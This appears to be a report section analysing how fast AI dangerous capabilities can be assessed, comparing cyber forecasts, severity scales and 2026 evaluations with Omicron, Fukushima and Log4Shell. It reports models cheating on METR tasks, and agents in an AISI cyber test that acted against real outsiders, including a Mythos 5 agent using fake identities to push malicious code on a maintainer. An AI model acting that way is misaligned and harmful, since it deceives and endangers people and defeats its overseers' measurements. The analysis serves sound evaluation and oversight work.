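### Trend lines as a substitute

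Without a causal model, assessors can still extrapolate from past results, just as people predicted tides and eclipses from records long before they understood gravity. The cyber forecasts of 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of how well extrapolation works for AI.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's "time horizon", the length of hacking task, in an expert's working time, that it can reliably complete. If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be:

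*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described performance in some areas as doubling at that rate. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, or two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more on every attempt.

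Other groups reported different rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research tested models with help from ten security professionals and got two doubling times, depending on where the trend began.

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in one year |
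|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 | 7.2 times |

All five rows describe rapid growth. But changing only the starting date nearly doubles Lyptus's estimate of growth in a year, and the data don't show which starting date is right for predicting the next model.

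AISI called its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". It had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12, so the newest models were close to the limit of what the tests could measure. To check whether any one model had distorted the trend before Mythos Preview, AISI left out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measured only how much the estimate depended on individual past models, so it couldn't allow for a change in the trend itself.

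Later forecasts were no better. AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had done so by 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a rapid advance since April. AISI had been raising its forecasts during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but progress still exceeded them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as now seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. This is a sensible warning, but without a mechanism AISI has no firmer grounds for expecting the acceleration to continue than it had for expecting the earlier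 trend to hold.

Trend lines don't always fail. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the newest models' performance is in line with long-term trends and isn't a sudden jump. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year, and they were largely right. The Forum represents AI companies, which may prefer their products to look unsurprising, but the forecast's accuracy is still evidence for its argument. This forecast was also easier to make than the time-horizon forecast, because a score of 60% has little room to rise faster than expected before it reaches 100%, whereas a time horizon can grow tenfold. Both forecasts looked reasonable at the time, and an official couldn't have known which one to trust until later results came in.

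When a water gauge's reading conflicts with the decay-heat calculation, an engineer has reason to suspect the gauge. A trend line for AI capabilities doesn't provide the same check on measurements, because when a new model's results depart from the trend, forecasters usually have to revise the trend line.

Another substitute is to watch for a less dangerous "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a company might test whether its models can find flaws in programs and expect some warning before they can exploit those flaws. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap may be shorter than the time between tests. The two abilities may also arrive together if they have a common cause, such as a better method of elicitation. A causal model could show that one ability has to come first. Without such a model, the order in which abilities appeared in earlier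 AI systems is only a precedent.

Agencies can still forecast. They could publish a range instead of a single line, record how far past forecasts missed, and widen the range accordingly. After 2026, an agency would have to leave a lot of room for faster progress, but it would have only a handful of past forecasts, most of them about cyber tasks, from which to judge how much.

### Mechanism or fast measurement?

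Causal models were only partly responsible for the speed of the earlier assessments, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Omicron is the clearest counterexample. Two of the three reasons WHO gave for classifying the variant, signs of more reinfection and an unusually fast rise, came from counting cases.

Scientists estimated Omicron's growth advantage statistically too. If *x* is Omicron's share of new infections and the rest are Delta, the variant it was replacing, a standard model is:

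ln [*x* / (1 − *x*)] = *c* + *s* × *t*

Here *t* is time in days, *c* depends on the starting share, and *s* is the daily growth advantage. Viana and colleagues estimated *s* at about 0.24 for Gauteng, so the ratio of Omicron to Delta grew more than fivefold each week. This calculation requires no knowledge of spike and would have worked just as well for a variant whose mutations no laboratory had studied. It couldn't show whether Omicron was spreading because it passed more easily between people or because it infected people who were immune to Delta. The knowledge about antibodies was valuable for answering that question.

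Researchers learned how ill Omicron would make people mostly from hospital records in South Africa, England and Scotland in the second half of December, because the genome didn't settle the question. Even with those records, they had to separate the effect of the virus from that of widespread immunity.

At Fukushima, people had good physical models but couldn't always use them. Japan had a computer system for predicting where a radioactive release would travel, but it required an estimate of how much material was escaping, and the plant's damaged instruments couldn't provide one. Officials drew evacuation zones as circles around the plant. Wind and rain left heavy contamination to the north-west, including in the village of Iitate, most of which is more than 30 km from the plant. Measurements from the ground and the air revealed the pattern, and in April the government told the villagers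 to leave.

Analysts scored the Log4Shell flaw mainly from how it worked. But Apache's first fix left some configurations vulnerable, even though its engineers had all the source code. They also couldn't have determined from the code how many attackers would use the flaw.

The lack of a causal model doesn't rule out rapid assessment of AI. A genuine success in a test can be reason enough to start protecting people, and an agency can get some test results within hours.

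The agency lacks a way to extend the measurement to cases it hasn't tested. The laboratory in Durban tested a small number of blood samples, but biologists knew that other Omicron viruses had nearly the same spike, so the result was relevant far beyond Durban. Engineers could infer from one vulnerable copy of Log4j that every machine with the same version and settings was vulnerable. But if an AI model breaks into one simulated network and fails against another, the assessor doesn't know which features of the networks made the difference, and so can't predict with much confidence how the model would do against a third.

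Knowing the mechanism also helps people decide what to measure. Virologists facing a new variant know they need to measure how fast it spreads, how well it evades immunity and how ill it makes people. For an AI model, the list of abilities to test depends largely on what the testers can imagine. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also learned from genomic data and might notice a biological threat that people have missed. A cyber test would not reveal that ability, however quickly an agency ran it.

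## No agreed scale of severity

Suppose the agency has tested the right ability and got an undisputed result: a model broke into a well-defended network in three attempts out of ten. The agency still has to tell ministers, banks and other governments how serious this is. Reactor accidents are rated from 0 to 7 and software flaws are scored out of 10, but AI test results have no equivalent scale.

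### What the older scales measure

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990, four years after Chernobyl. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and events with no safety significance are rated 0. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and the loss of layers of protection, then assign the highest level that any of these justifies. The designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

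At Fukushima Daiichi, officials had different evidence for each rating. Level 4 reflected what they knew about Unit 1 a day after the tsunami. They moved to Level 5 because they had concluded that fuel in the reactors was damaged. Level 7 came from an estimate of the total release. For this, raters convert each radioactive substance into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They count caesium-137, which contaminates land for decades, 40 times as heavily. Japan's regulator estimated that the plant had released 130,000 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity) of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137:

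130,000 + 40 × 6,100 = 374,000 terabecquerels

Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands, so the estimate could have been several times too high without changing the level.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws. In version 3.1, which analysts used for Log4Shell, they answer eight questions, and all but one of the answers correspond to a fixed number:

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Number |
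|---|---|---|
| Where can an attack come from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complicated is the attack? | Simple | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | 0.85 |
| Can the attack affect more than the vulnerable component? | Yes | Changes the formula |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
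| How much can the attacker shut down? | High | 0.56 |

The last three numbers give a measure of damage, *D*:

*D* = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915

Because the attack can affect more than Log4j itself, the formula for impact is:

7.52 × (*D* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*D* − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

The first four numbers show how easy the flaw is to exploit:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Analysts add the two results and multiply by 1.08:

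1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.7

Log4Shell scored 10.0 because the scale stops at 10. If analysts had decided that the attack affected only the vulnerable component, a slightly different formula would have given 9.8.

WHO used categories instead of numbers. Under its 2021 definitions, a "variant of interest" became a "variant of concern" if it did at least one of three things to a degree that mattered for global health: spread more easily or otherwise worsen the epidemic, cause worse or different disease, or weaken vaccines, treatments, tests or other measures. Omicron qualified because of its effect on the epidemic, before its severity was known. A hospital manager therefore couldn't use the label to work out how many beds to prepare.

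### An event, a property and a potential

INES mostly rates events that have happened at a particular place. CVSS rates a property of code, and WHO's categories describe properties of a virus in a population with a given level of immunity. An AI capability is a potential for harm, and how much harm follows depends largely on things outside the model.

A rough formula for the extra harm that a model causes in a year is:

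extra harm = *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *d*

Here *n* is the number of attacks people attempt with the model, *p*₀ their chance of success without it, *p*₁ their chance with it, and *d* the damage from each success. Suppose the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 10%, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The extra harm can still vary widely without any change to the model's weights. It is $4 million if a few people have access and make 50 attempts, and $400 million if the developer publishes the weights and people make 5,000 attempts. If the victims then fix enough flaws to bring *p*₁ down to 3%, the extra harm falls to $50 million.

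The older scales cover some kinds of potential harm. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nothing had escaped, but raters still gave the event a Level 3. They could do this because engineers had designed the plant with a known set of protective layers, and the raters could check how many were left. CVSS also describes what an attacker could do, but only to a machine running known code.

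Someone assessing an AI model could also count protective layers, such as the security around the weights and the filters on requests, but would have no upper bound on what the model could do if all of those layers failed.

### The levels that companies use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical either by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

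These definitions contain no figures. One assessor could take "many" to mean ten systems and another a hundred. Neither definition specifies how often the model must succeed or how much an attack may cost. A model that barely reaches High gets the same label as one close to Critical.

OpenAI sometimes says it cannot rule out a capability level instead of assigning one. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. This is a sensible way to act on a lower bound, but an outsider can't tell from "could not rule out" whether OpenAI thought Critical capabilities were likely or barely possible.

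Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help more capable teams make novel weapons that could do far more damage. The thresholds differ in both the people helped and the weapons those people can make, so a model that mainly helps experts produce a known weapon doesn't clearly meet either.

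For biology, OpenAI's levels are similar. High covers helping novices with known threats, and Critical largely covers novel threats. So two competitors have come close to a shared scale in one field, although each still decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. The levels exist mainly to tell a company's own staff which safeguards they need, so a bank that hears a model is "High" doesn't learn what to do.

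### From 11.3 hours to more than 270

METR's time horizon is a number, so it is easier to compare across companies. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In a simplified form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ]

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *k* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 50%.

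METR's 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, or roughly 4.6 doublings. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's results, that is about 19 months of progress.

Cheating on only some tasks can produce such a gap. If *k* were 0.8, for example, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete about 43% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete about 91%. Scoring roughly half of the attempts at long tasks differently could therefore account for most of the gap. METR also has few tasks that take people more than a couple of days, so the 270-hour estimate depends heavily on extending the curve beyond the data.

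METR can count cheating as failure or as success, but neither count shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. An official would need to see both figures and know why they differ.

Even an agreed time horizon would measure how long a task is, not how dangerous it is. A model might do a week of routine programming that threatens nobody, while a few minutes of advice on the right step could rescue someone's failing attempt to make a pathogen.

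### Ten incidents on one scale

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) starts from incidents instead of capabilities. It sets out rules for deciding when an AI incident calls for international action and tests them on ten cases.

Under these rules, an assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event lead to escalation at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. For anything else, the assessor treats the incident and any earlier ones with the same root cause as one, then rates the harm on a five-level scale. Harm at Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") leads to escalation if it spreads across borders. Near misses can lead to a milder response,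 an alert.

Five of the ten cases led to escalation: a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Claude, sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian propaganda operations. Two led to alerts, and the rules discarded the other three. One of those three, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, was discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

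One of the alerts describes an event whose potential harm was much greater than its actual harm. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 1.5 million access tokens, digital keys that let software log in to a service. The actual harm rated Level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues put the potential harm at Level 4 or 5 if somebody had exploited the weakness. A single-number scale would leave out one of these ratings.

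The scale also had no rule for adding up harms across categories, which was a problem for rating the deepfakes. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people in them. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate Level 2 or 3, and the whole set Level 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached Level 3 in several categories of harm and Level 4 in none. The same was true of the psychological harm to chatbot users. In both cases, the decision to escalate depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

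Existing laws also have gaps. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These are easy to apply once the facts are known, but a breach that harms 10,000 people less seriously falls below them. The EU's AI Act refers to serious harm to a person's health without giving developers a way to measure it. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which combine several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

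Ten cases are too few to establish how often such rules fail, and the researchers designed the rules they tested. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. A shared scale is supposed to make assessors agree, but the study didn't measure whether they would.

The study is also little help to an official assessing a new model before it has done any harm. The rules for immediate escalation come closest to being useful here. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these rules exist because there is little time to intervene and no single organisation can see the whole path from the model to the harm. The rules need only a list of events, much as WHO's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox without rating it first.

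### The warnings of 2 December 2026

In December 2026, the US government published two assessments of the same AI discoveries on the same day, and many readers thought they contradicted each other.

The discoveries were about encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the systems that protect most internet traffic. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand such a machine. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

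According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic privately shared some findings about lattices with several cryptographers on 16 November. Rumours spread before it published them. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 27 November of an upcoming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. Two days later, an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. He said his post was not an announcement, but by then people were speculating that AI had broken the encryption the internet depends on.

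One of four papers Anthropic published on the evening of 30 November described a quantum attack that unreleased Claude models had found on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack was faster than any known method on very large versions of these problems, but far slower at the sizes used in practice. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this kind of lattice.

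Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and that this, together with quantum computing, was a "significant threat". It told the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it said the latest AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

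That night, eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged organisations to make the change as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but he couldn't give details. Reuters could not reconcile the joint statement with the NSA's warning or with Prince's, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026).

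Other journalists supplied their own interpretations. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, wrote that American security agencies couldn't agree on whether AI was a threat to encryption. But the NSA had signed both statements, so this wasn't simply a dispute between agencies. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, claimed more than the NSA had. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA's guidance did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened an algorithm. The NSA even suggested larger versions of RSA as a stopgap for systems that couldn't change yet.

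### Two answers to two questions

The statements are compatible if they address different questions. The NSA was advising people who protect military and intelligence secrets about a change that takes years, while the joint statement addressed whether everyone's encryption was in danger now. They also covered different threats. The NSA applied "significant" to AI discoveries and quantum computing together, and the joint statement's reassurance was about the AI advances.

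A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why timing matters so much. Let *x* be the number of years for which some data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. The data is at risk if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

An enemy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until it can read them. If the attack is ten years away and replacing the encryption takes five, delay is already dangerous for a military plan that must stay secret for 20 years, because 20 + 5 is more than 10. For a card payment whose details matter for one year, there is still time, because 1 + 5 is less than 10. The same discovery can therefore be urgent for an intelligence agency and no immediate problem for a shop. If the discovery cuts the time until the attack from ten years to five, the shop has to hurry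 as well.

Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, agrees with much of this interpretation. He takes the announcement to mean that AI is producing results that threaten the encryption now in use, so there may be less time to change it than people expected. He also says that people who concluded that current encryption was already unsafe misread the warnings.

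But only a small group of people could check this explanation. Sabin's *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (2026) notes that the NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms involved. A US official quoted in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, said that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) says that The New York Times and the Financial Times both reported that the NSA had earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The NSA, OpenAI and Anthropic have neither confirmed nor denied this. If it's true, some officials were more worried than the joint statement suggests, though they may have been worried about the next discovery.

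### What the outside cryptographers could settle

The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed Anthropic's published attack on the day it appeared. The group had 21 members, from universities including MIT and Stanford, and several had seen the findings in advance. It concluded that breaking today's lattice standards this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. The weakest security level the US standards allow is meant to be about as hard to break as trying every 128-bit key, which takes about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

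Independent researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack would require a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains. The group still expected people to improve the attack. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography and to build systems whose algorithms they can replace quickly. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice.

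The cryptographers could be this quick because they were assessing a product of the model, a mathematical method set out in a paper. Their field also has a shared measure of severity, the amount of computation an attack needs. Outsiders couldn't publicly assess the discovery behind the NSA's warning because the NSA hadn't described it. With a severity scale, the government could have said how soon the danger might arrive and whom it affected without revealing the method, which would still have needed to stay secret.

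Even the quick verdict came too late to prevent the alarm. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to tell the public that major cryptocurrencies were safe. An early note saying who was not affected would have answered much of the speculation without requiring a severity scale.

### How agreed are the older scales?

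The older fields also went through emergencies without a shared scale, so the contrast with AI is weaker than it looks. INES didn't exist at the time of Chernobyl, and CVSS dates from 2005, after people had been exploiting software flaws for decades. WHO published its definitions of variants about a year into the pandemic, after national agencies had started using their own.

Japan's government ordered the evacuation around Fukushima without waiting for a rating on INES, the international scale for nuclear events. It declared a nuclear emergency on the evening of 11 March, under a law that set out which plant failures required one. INES is mainly used to tell the public how serious an event is, while nuclear plants have separate emergency classes for deciding what people should do. An AI agency would need to decide whether its scale was for informing the public or guiding the response.

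CVSS is in daily use although experts dispute its formula. In 2018, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute complained that its designers had never properly justified the weights. They also objected that the formula does arithmetic on ranked categories. Nothing in the method justifies scoring "high" damage as 0.56 or multiplying the result by 1.08. The 2023 edition replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaw.

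Scorers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier scores. In a 2023 study led by Julia Wunder, 59 CVSS users rescored some flaws, and 68% of the users gave different severity ratings the second time. Scores can also change as researchers learn more about a flaw. The second flaw in Log4j first got a 3.7 because it seemed only to let an attacker slow a program down. Within days, researchers found that it could let an attacker run code, and the score went up to 9.0.

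The older fields agreed to use a scale without agreeing that it was right. The scale was still useful, because a company could promise to fix every software flaw scored above 9.0 within a week, and its customers knew what that meant. The lack of an agreed scale is therefore a weaker barrier to rapid assessment of AI than the lack of an upper bound or a causal model. People can agree on a scale without waiting for a scientific discovery.

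### What a crude shared scale would hide

A crude scale would probably be better than none for decisions that people can prepare in advance, such as which officials to call or when to give outside testers access. But it would be a poor basis for telling anyone they are safe, and it could rank threats in the wrong order.

Suppose an agency marks a threat as red if its probability is above 50% and its damage above $1 billion, amber if only one of these is true, and green if neither is. A threat with a 45% chance of causing $900 million of damage is then green, while one with a 55% chance of causing $100 million is amber. Yet the expected damage is $405 million from the green threat and $55 million from the amber one. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that risk tables that sort threats this way can be worse than useless when the likelier threats tend to be the less damaging ones.

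Scales also fail to distinguish among the most severe cases. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated Level 7, the highest level on the nuclear event scale, although Chernobyl released far more radioactive material. Many people took the shared rating to mean that the accidents were equally bad. The CVSS formula for software flaws gives Log4Shell 10.7, but scores are capped at 10.0. If AI keeps improving, most new models could soon fall into the highest category of a scale written for today's models.

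A severity scale also depends on whose harm counts. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements, and that harms which are easy to count, such as property damage, tend to get more attention. A scale for cyberattacks alone would avoid some of these comparisons, but it wouldn't cover other dangers.

In its risk evaluations from 2023 onward, WHO rated new variants separately for growth, escape from antibodies and severity of disease, and stated how confident the assessors were in each rating. A variant could be rated high on growth and low on severity without anyone having to average the two.

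An AI agency could do the same for a model's capabilities, who can get access to it, how soon it could cause harm and how well defended the likely targets are. The agency would have to state the capability rating as "at least Level 3", alongside the elicitation set-ups and the date. Journalists would still tend to drop the "at least" from headlines, just as readers of an INES level can forget that the first rating is provisional.

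## How the differences showed in the cyber assessments of April to December 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its findings on the model six days later. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access, and security experts cited its findings widely. By December, AISI, OpenAI and others had tested several stronger models, so we can check the early judgements against later results.

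### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a small company network with weak defences. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI built in a route to the goal. No publicly released model had finished the range before April, according to cursdeguvernare.ro. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported a significant improvement on long attacks of this kind and continued progress on shorter hacking challenges.

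In May, AISI published results for the newer checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the rise from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with one between 26% and 88%. If the two checkpoints had been equally good, the newer one would still have had at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because one genuine success there was enough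 to establish an ability that no model had shown before.

AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising at that limit. A larger budget might have raised the April figure of 30%, and a newer checkpoint was on its way, so the figure was a minimum and a misleading measure of what Mythos Preview could do. But the main finding, that a model could now carry out a long attack from start to finish without help, has held up in every later test.

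The April test couldn't show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, so it gave no grounds for reassuring banks with good defences.

### Was Washington caught unprepared?

Mythos Preview prompted a hurried response in Washington. In early May, a senior White House adviser said the government was considering an order requiring developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must for new drugs. By that evening, the White House chief of staff had distanced the administration from the idea. On 8 May, Bailey (2026) wrote in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* that an AI capability jump had caught the administration "flat-footed".

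Bailey thinks the government was partly to blame. In March, the Defense Secretary had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company with that label, he argues, can't easily give officials a clear view of what is coming. The episode suits his case for a stronger government testing body. But lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because the US already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with agreements to test models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

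CAISI's later treatment supports his broader point that the government was improvising. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order. After the president signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI had also lost a new director in April, when the White House asked him to resign days after he started.

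CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July. In August the White House settled the details of a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But in November CAISI still had no permanent head and had not resumed regular publication, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

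None of this followed from the technical differences between AI and a virus or a reactor. Washington had a test result within days but no agreed plan for what to do with one.

### When a test harms outsiders

AISI's own tests caused the next emergency. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system running a cyber evaluation. The evaluation compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the models internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

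The most serious incident was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code after a 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, warned him about it. Two accounts run by the agent argued with Demir in public. He didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and told Reuters that he began to doubt his own conclusion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious.

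AISI has found no harm beyond the attempts themselves, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active since 25 July.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure how often a model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. Most of the activity came from one agent, which left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Errors in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that they couldn't finish the task within its intended scope, although agents acted against outsiders in some runs without that problem. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people they acted against were real.

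AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week, having restricted internet access, set up real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Anthropic had its own incidents in July and stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes how agents in an evaluation run by Trajectory Labs probed the group's website and impersonated its staff in October, but reached no private data.

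These incidents show a drawback of testing for a lower bound on a model's ability. To get closer to the model's true ability, a tester has to give it better tools, more freedom and fewer filters, and each of these makes an accident more likely or more serious.

### How laboratories handle dangerous pathogens

Biologists have had rules for this kind of danger for decades. Before they start laboratory work, they assign it one of four biosafety levels, based on the procedure as well as the microbe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a laboratory could sequence a patient's sample under moderate precautions, but growing live virus generally required level 3, where air flows into the room and staff handle the virus in ventilated cabinets. The laboratory in Durban that tested antibodies against Omicron worked at that level.

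In biology, a new microbe or procedure also calls for a new risk assessment. AISI had decided that internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Under the biologists' practice, the arrival of Mythos 5 would have been a reason to reassess the test before running it.

The biosafety rules are harder to apply to AI in other respects. A virologist can learn about as much about a virus in a ventilated cabinet as on an open bench, but taking away a model's internet access changes the elicitation set-up and may lower its score. Biologists can also usually guess how dangerous a microbe is from its relatives, whereas AI testers are still trying to find out how dangerous a new model is. When laboratories receive an unknown microbe, they start with strict containment and relax it later.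 AI testers could do the same, though the model's first score may be lower as a result.

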